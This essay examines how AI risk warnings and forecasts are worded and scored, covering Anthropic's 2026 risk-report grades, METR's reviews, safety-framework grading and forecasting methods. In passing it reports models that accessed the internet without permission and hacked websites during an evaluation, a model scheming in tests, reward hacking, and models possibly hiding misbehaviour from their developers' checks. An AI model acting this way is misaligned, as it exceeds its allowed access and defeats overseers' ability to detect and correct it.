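Leaving out safeguards that were needed is also much worse than adding ones that weren't. Unnecessary safeguards slow down some legitimate biologists and use some computing power, but the developer can relax them later, whereas it can't undo an attack. If the harm done by the safeguards is a thousandth of the loss they would prevent, they are worth having whenever the probability of that loss exceeds 0.1%, and few tests could show that the probability is lower.

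These arguments justify the safeguards, but they don't make the finding a forecast. A reader learns only that the company couldn't show that the risk was below a certain level, which may be very low. A health agency deciding how much to spend on preparing for an attack would still need an estimate of the risk. And if no new model can pass the test any more, the company will give the same warning every time, and it may as well make the safeguards standard.

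### The grades in Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic has rated the risk of serious harm from its models' own misbehaviour several times. Its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) rated the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". In February 2026 Anthropic called the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, rated the risk very low but higher than for earlier models. In August Anthropic raised the rating to "low".

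The April wording is more informative than its "very low" label. Anthropic thought the risk had gone up, but the label covered both the old level and the new one, so someone who tracked only the label would not have noticed the increase until August.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August document, has graded claims throughout. One is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Misalignment here means roughly that a model's internal processing leads it towards conduct that a fully informed, reasonable person would object to. It is pervasive if it occurs across a broad range of situations. Anthropic supports the claim on four grounds, each with its own grade:

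| Ground | How likely such misalignment is on that ground |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | unlikely |
| Experience with training designed to produce bad behaviour | somewhat unlikely |
| The specific training of the models in question | somewhat unlikely |
| Anthropic's alignment tests on these models | unlikely |

Four independent grounds, none stronger than "unlikely", can add up to "very unlikely". Suppose a reader starts at 50%, and "unlikely" evidence alone would lower her estimate to 20% and "somewhat unlikely" evidence to 35%. Two independent grounds of each kind would together lower it to about 1.8%. If all four described the same evidence, her estimate should fall only to 20%.

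The grounds do overlap. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a claim-by-claim summary on the forum LessWrong, many of them depend on another claim, that the models probably can't hide misbehaviour from the company's checks. If the reader gave that claim a 10% chance of being false, and would go back to 50% if it were, her overall estimate would be about 6.6% instead of 1.8%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic acknowledges many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

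Words that grade risk, such as "unlikely" or "low", are another difficulty. Mowshowitz welcomes the definitions section in Anthropic's report, but the terms he goes through distinguish kinds of misalignment, such as known from unknown and pervasive from context-dependent, and none of them is a grade of risk. Official glossaries disagree about "very unlikely", as they do about "likely". It means 5% to 20% in the US intelligence standard and at most 10% in the IPCC's. A 15% chance of a hidden fault that could contribute to a catastrophe would be alarming, while a 0.1% chance might not be.

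"Low" is vaguer still because it combines probability with harm. Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that its precautions would fail to prevent. This could be expressed in a unit such as expected deaths per year, so that readers could compare it with other risks.

Some of the reasons for the change from "very low" to "low" are public. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic thought its claims supported "very low" but chose "low" out of caution, because it had become less certain. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* reports that Anthropic was less confident in one of the four grounds, the evidence from deliberately bad training, after a hacking incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

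Readers therefore know which way the rating moved and roughly why, but they can't predict whether, for instance, another incident of the same kind would raise it to "moderate" or a year without incidents would return it to "very low". Mowshowitz also pointed out that the overall rating could hardly have been "very low" anyway, because Anthropic separately rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts.

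Several of the claims rely on the company having seen no sign of a problem, which is good evidence only if the company would probably have noticed one. Mowshowitz doubts this because Anthropic hadn't noticed that its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. It found out in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. This should lower a reader's estimate of how much the company notices, though it doesn't prove that anything worse went unseen.

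Some of the most informative passages contained no grades. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in the section on chemical and biological weapons. For eleven months, until April 2026, filters meant to stop a model from helping to build a biological weapon didn't run on contractors' conversations. As a result, Anthropic revised a rating it had given in February. The dates and the number of conversations let outsiders see which assumption had been wrong and for how long, information that a rating of "low" could not have given them.

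### METR's reviews of the automated-research sections

Anthropic's February 2026 report also covered the danger that a model might automate research and development, and so speed up AI progress or weapons work beyond anyone's control. The company concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe in this way was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report didn't adequately support it.

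By then most of the tests of autonomous work had become too easy for the models, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR criticised the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options, and noted from its own earlier research that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The overall argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before it could do all of it.

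The missing answer makes little difference to the statistical limit. If 16 randomly chosen people had all said no, up to 17% of the staff could still have disagreed with them, at 95% confidence. With 15 people, the limit would be 18%. It matters much more whether staff would have answered differently if the model had been capable. If they tend to say no either way, both confirmation measures are zero, and a survey of 1,600 people would provide no more confirmation.

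METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A forecaster with the same record would get a good Brier score for "very low". METR's review assessed whether a reader in February had good reason to believe the rating, which a Brier score can't measure.

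METR recommended more detailed surveys and other indicators that would give earlier notice of progress. By August Anthropic had such indicators, and the dispute shifted to their wording. The company's threshold was twice the rate of progress before AI assistance. Its public report described AI's effect on its research as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a consultant's account by Brinsa (2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

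"Not yet by a factor of 2" would be just as true of a factor of 1.1, which is far below 2, as of Anthropic's estimate of 1.97. If the 90% range for that estimate ran from about 1.3 to 3, the chance that the real factor was above 2 would be about 48%. Anthropic suspected its estimate was too high, which would lower that chance, but readers of the public sentence had no reason to think the question was close.

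METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. METR also thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed while the risk is still low. Readers therefore can't tell from a "low" rating whether the models have crossed it.

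Anthropic had also reworded the threshold in the August report. Mowshowitz found the new version harder to parse but acceptable. He expects AI companies to change a threshold, or get around it some other way, whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. A company with good reasons for a change could address this suspicion by also publishing its verdict under the old wording.

METR investigated the speed-up in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main result, according to Brinsa, was that most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.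 METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), read the assessment as showing that Anthropic had passed METR's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

Readers can see how uncertain these figures are and which assumptions affect them, but can't check most of the evidence. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of what METR found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know what is missing. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

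An outside review is also weaker evidence if the company could have stopped it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto their review, which they based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic asked for no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Without that disclosure, readers would have had to consider that a harsher review might have gone unpublished, just as red-team campaigns can go unreported.

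### Commitments that nothing would break

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in September in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues that checking company claims is premature because they are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. In her view, no company publishes a set of claims that covers all the important questions about losing control of AI. She thinks outside investigators should spend less effort auditing safety cases and more producing evidence, and should publish enough of it for other scientists to reach their own conclusions.

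Cotra expects this openness to let rival developers copy safety methods that work, give outside scientists the facts they now lack to join the debate, and let anyone judge whether an evaluator did a good job. She accepts that full openness is impossible. METR's own report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but left out the prompts.

The redactions in METR's November assessment show how hard her standard is to meet. But a company can be more precise without revealing secrets. Anthropic would disclose hardly more about its research by writing "between 1.5 and 2.5 times as fast, most likely just under 2" than by writing "not yet by a factor of 2", and later evidence could count against the more precise estimate.

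The policies behind these reports are often just as loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded the documents in which twelve companies set out how they would manage catastrophic risks, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low marks.

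Much of Stelling and colleagues' criticism concerns wording. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. A company that promises it "may consider" a pause keeps its promise whether or not it pauses, so outsiders can't use the promise to predict the company's decision or to judge it afterwards. Some companies had also weakened their commitments over time without clear justification.

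All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues want companies to state this limit as a probability and a severity. For example, a company might write that it will accept at most a one in 10,000 chance per year that its models contribute to an attack killing 1,000 people. Calling a risk "low" could then mean that it is below that limit, and a reviewer could ask whether the evidence supports that claim.

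The percentages are rough because the grading involves judgement and covers only whether a commitment is present, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. A cautious company with a vague policy would score badly. Stelling and colleagues published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a company can identify any score it disputes.

### Predictions before the results

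Clear wording and good evidence don't help if the person who approves a release hasn't understood them. Barrett and colleagues worry that this is becoming more common, because developers are in a hurry and AI can now write a coherent-looking safety case that nobody has thought through. They want decision-makers to show that they can explain the case, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it.

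Two of the proposed tests resemble methods from forecasting and red teaming. In one, the decision-maker logs predictions before the red-team results arrive. In the other, she looks for errors planted in the material.

With a log, colleagues could answer some of the questions that Anthropic's grades leave open. If an executive who rates a leak as "unlikely" has to write 3% or 30% beside it, colleagues can see what she means and assess her record with a proper scoring rule. If she gave testers a 10% chance of getting private messages out of the email assistant within a day, and they did it in twenty minutes, her understanding of the safeguards was probably wrong, and she should reconsider the other claims that depend on it.

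Planting errors in a safety case tests how well its reader catches mistakes. An executive who finds eight of ten planted errors would probably also have noticed a serious mistake in the real argument. If she finds only two, her approval is weak evidence that the argument is sound.

Barrett and colleagues devised these tests but haven't tried them on decision-makers. One likely obstacle is the small number of decisions. Someone who approves six releases a year would have to log many predictions for each, perhaps one for every test in the plan, before anyone could judge her calibration.

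## Warnings about events that are rare, distant or prevented

An executive who logs a prediction for every test will have a record that colleagues can score within a few years. Nobody can build such a record for catastrophes, because they are rare, some forecasts of them run to the year 2100, and a good warning may prevent the failure it describes.

### A tenfold exaggeration that costs almost nothing

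Suppose the coding agent's damage has a 0.1% chance per deployment of spreading to someone else's systems, and a tester estimates 1%. Her error worsens her expected Brier score by (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. Estimating 50% when the true chance is 40% worsens it by 0.01, over 120 times as much.

Operators would care far more about her mistake than about his. In the three-level warning service, a 1% chance of spreading damage triggers a red warning and operators switch the agent off, while a 0.1% chance triggers no warning.

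Many similar cases would expose the exaggeration if someone scored them separately. In 1,000 deployments, the chance of three or fewer such events would be 98% if the true risk were 0.1%, but only 1% if the true risk were 1%. This method doesn't work for an event that can happen only once.

### Scores that shrink as events get rarer

Yes-or-no scores have a different weakness. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, point out that the traditional ones degenerate to trivial values as events become rarer. As an invented example, suppose a tester watches a million deployments for three kinds of harm, and for each kind issues exactly as many warnings as there are events:

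| Events | Hits | Hits expected by luck | Critical success index | Peirce score | SEDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,200 | 100 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 180 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.61 |

She gets 32 times as many hits as she would by chance for the most common harm, and 1,000 times as many for the rarest. Yet her critical success index and Peirce score are both more than two thirds lower for the rarest harm.

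*Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) uses the Peirce score as its main yes-or-no measure because the score doesn't explicitly depend on the base rate. The score still tends to fall as events get rarer, because rarer events are usually harder to foresee, which lowers the hit rate.

The last column is Ferro and Stephenson's *symmetric extremal dependence index*. With *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false alarm rate, the formula in *PARDIG* (2026) simplifies to

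SEDI = ln{[*F*(1 − *H*)] ÷ [*H*(1 − *F*)]} ÷ ln[*F*(1 − *F*) × *H*(1 − *H*)].

Perfect warnings score 1 and random ones score 0. The logarithms keep the index from shrinking toward 0 as events become rarer. When a tester cuts her false alarm rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the Peirce score rises by only 0.0009, but on a logarithmic scale the change is as large as a cut from 10% to 1%. Finley's tornado forecasts, which had a Gilbert skill score of 0.22, score 0.75 on this index.

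An earlier index of the same family was easy to *hedge*, meaning forecasters could improve their scores by issuing forecasts they didn't believe. Ferro and Stephenson say their measures are harder to hedge and don't depend on the base rate. According to *Verification of extreme weather events*, meteorologists have since used the index on rain forecasts from the UK Met Office and the European weather centre.

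The index cannot score a reporter who warns about every deployment, because the formula would then require the logarithm of zero. It also does not make up for a shortage of data. The bottom row of the table is based on ten hits in a million deployments, and few testers will ever have that many cases.

### Judging forecasters only on disasters

Most people ask about a forecast only after something has gone badly wrong. In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. Three years later, a court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter for not warning the public, and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official.

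*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses this case to introduce a general problem. If people judge forecasts only when a catastrophe has happened, the best strategy is to always predict one.

The demonstration used 10,000 simulated outcomes, each made up of a signal and random noise. The "perfect" forecaster saw the signal and forecast accordingly. The "unconditional" forecaster ignored it and always forecast the long-run average of zero. The "extremist" saw the signal but added 2.5 to every forecast.

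| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist forecaster performed by far the worst across all outcomes but the best on the extreme ones. The perfect forecaster used the signal as well as anyone could, yet would have looked complacent to anyone who examined only the disasters.

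The same thing happens with the 1,000 invented deployments. On the 50 that lost data, reporter C, whose probabilities were accurate, has a Brier score of 0.48, while reporter D, who exaggerated, has 0.21. Someone who gave every deployment a 99% chance of data loss would score 0.0001 on those 50, but a much worse 0.93 on all 1,000. A journalist who starts from an incident database and looks for who predicted each failure will therefore find the person who said 99%.

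Forecasters who expect to be judged only after extreme events have a reason to exaggerate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the hypothetical example of a shop that checks its demand forecasts only when it runs out of strawberries by midday. A forecaster who overstates the chance of high demand looks skilled when demand soars, and nobody checks her forecasts while it stays normal.

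Standard advice can make this worse. When missing a rare event would have very serious consequences, CAWCR suggests that the hit rate may be more useful than squared-error scores, which heavily penalize over-forecasting. But a reporter can get a perfect hit rate by warning everyone, as reporter A did.

Lerch and colleagues advise against sorting cases by outcome. Reviewers can safely sort them by forecast instead, for example to check how often disaster followed a forecast of 40%. Those who care mostly about disasters can also use a weighted proper score, which gives more weight to the high end of the scale but still counts the cases without a disaster. A forecaster who exaggerates the risk is then penalized for every false alarm. The weighting may be unnecessary, though, because their theoretical analysis suggests that the ordinary logarithmic score is better at distinguishing between two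 forecasters.

### Probabilities of human extinction

Extinction is the extreme case, since there can be no record of times when it did and didn't happen to compare. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't base decisions on estimates of this risk. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

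One way to estimate the probability of an event is to count past cases, as car insurers do. Narayanan and Kapoor think that the cases people propose for AI, such as past animal extinctions and industrial revolutions, don't bear on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another way is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers can for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer large ones are. No comparable theory exists for AI. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which readers might trust if the forecaster had a good record.

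Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them gave 1% or less.

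Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that forecasters' track records can't show who is right. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. The first always reports it, while the second never reports less than 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster had the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

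These figures are so large because luck on ordinary events affects the scores far more than the difference between the forecasters does. If both forecasters answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on every event with a chance above 1%, so the luck on those events would cancel out. Roughly 100,000 shared questions would then be enough under either score, including about 1,000 on events with a chance below 1%. Nobody has a record that long either, and success on rare political or financial events might not carry over to extinction. The obstacle is a shortage of relevant cases, which a better scoring rule wouldn't fix.

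They also say that the logarithmic score penalises underestimating a rare event more than overestimating it, so a forecaster with only a vague range in mind should lean towards the top of it. The best report is the mean, as they say in a footnote. Someone who thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally likely to be the true probability should report about 0.5%, which is 50 times the low figure and half the high one. A reader who wants to minimise expected losses also needs the mean, so for that reader the higher report isn't a distortion.

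The hardest reply to answer came from a reader of the essay, who pointed out that the uncertainty also applies to the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, and they expect such restrictions to increase the risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can know that restrictions would increase it. A government that refuses a precaution is also acting as if the probability were below the cost-loss ratio, whether or not it has estimated that probability.

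Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are worthwhile at every estimate of the risk, even a negligible one. Where such policies are enough, no one needs to settle on an estimate. For heavy restrictions, they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom, so they examine only the biases that would inflate an estimate. This burden of proof is a political principle, and a reader can accept it without concluding that the risk is low.

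### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

A similar dispute concerns theories of AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI trained by anything like current methods will develop strange goals of its own and kill everyone once it is powerful enough. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about AI systems before that point.

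The three, who run the AI company Mechanize, want a theory that has passed some tests, but they don't demand to see a hostile superintelligence first. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make such capable models behave in a friendly way, and that after each surprise the pair said the result fit what they had always thought. They add that millions of people use AI every day and hardly ever catch it plotting. In their view, a colleague who brings biscuits to the office could be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

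Yudkowsky and Soares had given part of their answer in an online supplement to the book, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* It argues that an AI that truly wants to help and an AI with odd drives that usually lead to helpful conduct would behave alike on an ordinary day, so people should look at unusual and high-pressure situations to tell them apart. The supplement lists several such cases, including scheming by an early version of Claude Opus 4 in tests and the chatbot Grok making antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler".

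Barnett and colleagues answer that these failures are rare and look human, so they fit a theory of human-like drives better. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a forum user, S.K., counters that one version of ChatGPT developed an obsession with spirals, which few people would call human. Neither side said beforehand which behaviours would count as "alien", so the argument can't be settled now.

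S.K. has a stronger reply to the point that nobody has seen an AI plot a takeover. No existing AI could take over or survive without people, so even one with hostile goals would have little to gain from trying. If both theories predict that nobody will see an attempted takeover this year, not seeing one is no evidence for either.

Defenders of the book's view also say that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. Anyone can predict that a top chess program will beat an amateur, even if they can't predict its moves. The analogy has some merit, but the chess prediction relies on a long record of such games. An astronomer who predicted an asteroid strike could also predict the asteroid's position next month, which others could check before the strike.

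Correct predictions may earn little credit too. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' Effective Altruism Forum essay denied that Yudkowsky deserved credit for predicting that AI systems would exploit flaws in their training goals. Researchers already knew about this problem. A 1998 paper described a simulated cyclist that learned to ride in circles because it was rewarded for riding towards a target but not punished for riding away. In forecasting terms, the reference forecast already included this failure.

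Stating probabilities would clarify much of the dispute. Suppose serious misbehaviour in tests of the next models has a 90% chance under the theory of strange drives and a 60% chance under the rival theory. A reader who starts out thinking the two theories equally likely should give strange drives a 60% chance if the misbehaviour appears and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares may reasonably call today's models "noisy sources of evidence", but if misbehaviour in those models supports the theory of strange drives, its absence must count against the theory.

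The charge is a sound objection to how confidently people hold the theory. Unless they list the results that would have lowered their estimate, outsiders can't tell how much of that confidence the evidence justifies. The charge doesn't show that the theory is false, since some dangers might appear only in very capable systems. Critics of the theory should also say what results would change their minds. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to notice and fix problems as AI gradually becomes more powerful, but they don't say what kind of failure would make them reconsider.

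### Warnings that prevent the failure

An AI tester's best warnings may lead people to prevent the predicted failures, leaving no hits to count. A weather forecaster doesn't have this problem, because the public's response to a forecast doesn't change whether it rains.

Reporter C gave each of 100 unsandboxed deployments a 40% risk of data loss. If 75 of the operators read the warning and switch on a sandbox that cuts the risk to 1.1%, about 11 of the 100 will lose data instead of 40. C's Brier score on these deployments will be about 0.18, while reporter B, who gave every deployment a 5% risk, will score about 0.10. Lower scores are better, so C will appear to be the worse forecaster even though the warning saved about 29 operators from losing data.

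The cleanest remedy is to test the unrepaired system. The developer can keep the old version, give it dummy data and no sandbox, and run it on typical tasks. If it deletes files in about 40% of the trials, the warning was right. This works better for faults that testers can reproduce safely than for harm that depends on real users or attackers.

Alternatively, the tester can state her warning conditionally, such as "40% if the agent runs without a sandbox". A judge then scores the warning using only the operators who left the sandbox off. But they may be unusual. If they are mostly hobbyists with little data to lose, or people too careless to read warnings, the judge can't infer from their losses what would have happened to everyone else. Where the harm is minor, a developer can solve this by releasing the fix to a randomly chosen half of its customers a week early and comparing the two halves.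 Developers should not delay the fix for a severe fault to score a forecast.

Conditional scoring also tempts forecasters to overstate risks to avoid being scored. Suppose a tester forecasts the chance that a model will cause harm if the company releases it, and the company cancels the release whenever her forecast is above 10%. Forecasts above 10% are then never scored, so the company would need another way to check them, such as trials of the unreleased model.

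Extinction forecasts often leave out what precautions the forecaster assumed. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that a forecaster can estimate the danger from asteroids on the assumption that nobody tries to deflect them, and the warming from emissions on the assumption of no climate policy. There is no such baseline for AI, because making a system do what its users want is part of making a product that sells. A figure such as "3% by 2100" might be based on today's precautions, or on much better ones adopted after a scare. Two forecasters who agree about the danger could therefore give very different numbers. A useful forecast would give a separate probability for each level of precaution.

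### Scoring without waiting for the outcome

An early indicator can substitute for a distant outcome. It is a question that will be answered soon and whose answer would change people's estimate of the final event. For a 2024 study, *Conditional Trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and collected 75 such questions about AI risk. It then measured each question's *value of information*, which is how much the answer was expected to improve a forecast of extinction from AI by 2100.

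An invented example shows how such a measure works. A forecaster puts a catastrophe at 2%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that some AI system will evade its developer's control for a week before 2030. If that happens she would raise her estimate to 6%, and otherwise she would lower it to 1%. The expected improvement in her Brier score is

0.2 × (0.06 − 0.02)² + 0.8 × (0.01 − 0.02)² = 0.0004.

This is the same calculation as resolution, but done in advance from her own beliefs. A question with a 50% chance of "yes" that would move her estimate only to 2.2% or 1.8% is worth 0.000004, a hundredth as much. In the institute's study, eight superforecasters supplied the conditional estimates. Based on those estimates, interview questions that would resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites.

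Easily scored questions can be poor indicators. Narayanan and Kapoor cite one on Metaculus, where forecasters gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy.

A conditional tree still leaves the most important numbers unchecked. In 2030 a judge can score the forecaster's 20%, but not her 6% or 1%. If a whole group shares a mistaken theory, the method will select questions that would change that group's forecasts, and members could score well on every indicator without the theory ever being tested.

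*Reciprocal scoring* goes further and doesn't need outcomes at all. It rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. In tests on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring, and the 2022 tournament used it for its long-term questions. The method assumes that people get closer to the truth by working harder, and that they have no easier way to guess what the others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that either assumption holds for extinction. Forecasters who work harder have little more evidence to find, and they can now base their guesses on the tournament's published medians. A superforecaster who privately puts the probability of extinction at 5%, but remembers that the last median was 0.38%, would do best to answer close to 0.38%.

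The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed in 2004, tries to avoid rewarding the popular answer. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how common every answer will be. An answer earns

log₂(its actual share ÷ its average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean, and people earn a further amount for accurate predictions. Suppose 30% of testers say that a model conceals its mistakes, and the average prediction was 15%. Each of them gains one bit, while the 70% who said it doesn't, against a prediction of 85%, lose 0.28 bits. The idea is that people treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think. Someone who holds a view therefore expects it to be more common than the group predicts, and does best by reporting it honestly as long as the others do the same.

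The truth serum can reward honest opinions that are wrong. If a persuasive but mistaken essay had convinced those 30% in private, they would still earn one bit each. A group of testers could also agree beforehand to give an unexpected answer and push its share above the prediction. The truth serum was designed for matters of opinion and taste, and its formula includes nothing about the model the testers were asked about.

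Questions that do resolve provide a partial check on all these methods. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's short-term forecasts. Both the superforecasters and the domain experts had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Across that question and three on AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

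This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to prefer the superforecasters' figures if one has to use any, but it doesn't show that the experts' 3% is right, because fast progress and loss of control are different events. Across all the short-term questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had little to do with how likely they thought extinction was.

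## What issuers of warnings are paid and blamed for

Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy. Most people who write warnings about AI answer instead to employers, customers and courts, who rarely record every warning and mostly take notice after a failure.

### Why a safe warning pays

For the supplier of the invented email assistant, suppose a leak without a prior warning would cost M in lawsuits and lost customers, a warning with no leak would cost F in lost sales and ridicule, and a correct warning would cost nothing. By the same arithmetic as for the colour-coded warnings, the supplier does better by warning whenever the chance of a leak exceeds F ÷ (F + M).

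If M is 99 times F, the threshold is 1%. For a safe warning such as "the assistant may disclose confidential information", F is close to zero, so the threshold is too. The supplier should then attach the warning to everything it sells, and its lawyer can serve it well by adding the warning without consulting the engineers.

A specific warning has a much larger F. A supplier that predicts leaks in 4% of accounts may lose customers to a rival that publishes no figure, and an audit could embarrass it. The forecaster in Economou and colleagues' rain example did best by never issuing a red warning, also because of fear of embarrassment.

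Television forecasters have a similar problem, since viewers who get wet complain more than viewers who carry an umbrella for nothing. Nate Silver reports in his 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise* that when the Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, rain fell only about 5% of the time.

California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. A business that fails to warn can face penalties of up to $2,500 a day for each violation, and private citizens can sue and keep part of the penalty. The law sets no similar penalty for an unnecessary warning, and a sign usually costs less than a laboratory test. Hotels, car parks and coffee shops have put up the signs, so customers can't use them to tell which businesses are safer.

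### Boilerplate for investors

Since 2005 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required companies to describe their main risks in annual reports, as they already had to before first selling shares. These *risk factors* can protect a company from shareholder lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, so its lawyers have a reason to include everything. The SEC has tried to discourage this. For example, one of its reviewers told a building-materials company that a remark about markets affecting its pension fund was "too broad and generic".

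Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, tested whether readers benefit when companies describe their risks more specifically. To measure specificity, they used software to count the names of people, places and organisations in each risk section, along with dates, times, percentages and sums of money, and divided the total by the number of words. A sentence about a "China business" that relies on Microsoft scores higher than one about a "geographic segment" that relies on "one supplier".

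When a filing's risk section was more specific, share prices moved further, up or down, in the three days around the filing, and trading volume was higher. To check whether this was due to some lasting trait of the companies that wrote specific sections, Hope and colleagues applied each company's 2006 specificity score to its reports from 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required the section. The effect disappeared. They also studied analysts at Morgan Stanley, who publish an optimistic and a pessimistic valuation of each company. A wide gap between the two reliably predicted large price surprises over the next year only if the company's risk section was more specific.

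The price movements suggest that investors learned something, but they don't show that the disclosures were accurate. The software also can't distinguish useful details from padding, so a company could raise its score by adding its head office address. The market effects appeared only among companies with low *proprietary costs*, which had little to lose if competitors read their disclosures. Companies with more to lose wrote vaguer ones. AI developers are probably in the second group, so the study gives them little reason to expect a reward for precision.

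Detail can also reassure investors. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures* reports experiments in which people became more willing to invest when a company described the causes of a risk specifically, because the uncertainty felt more knowable.

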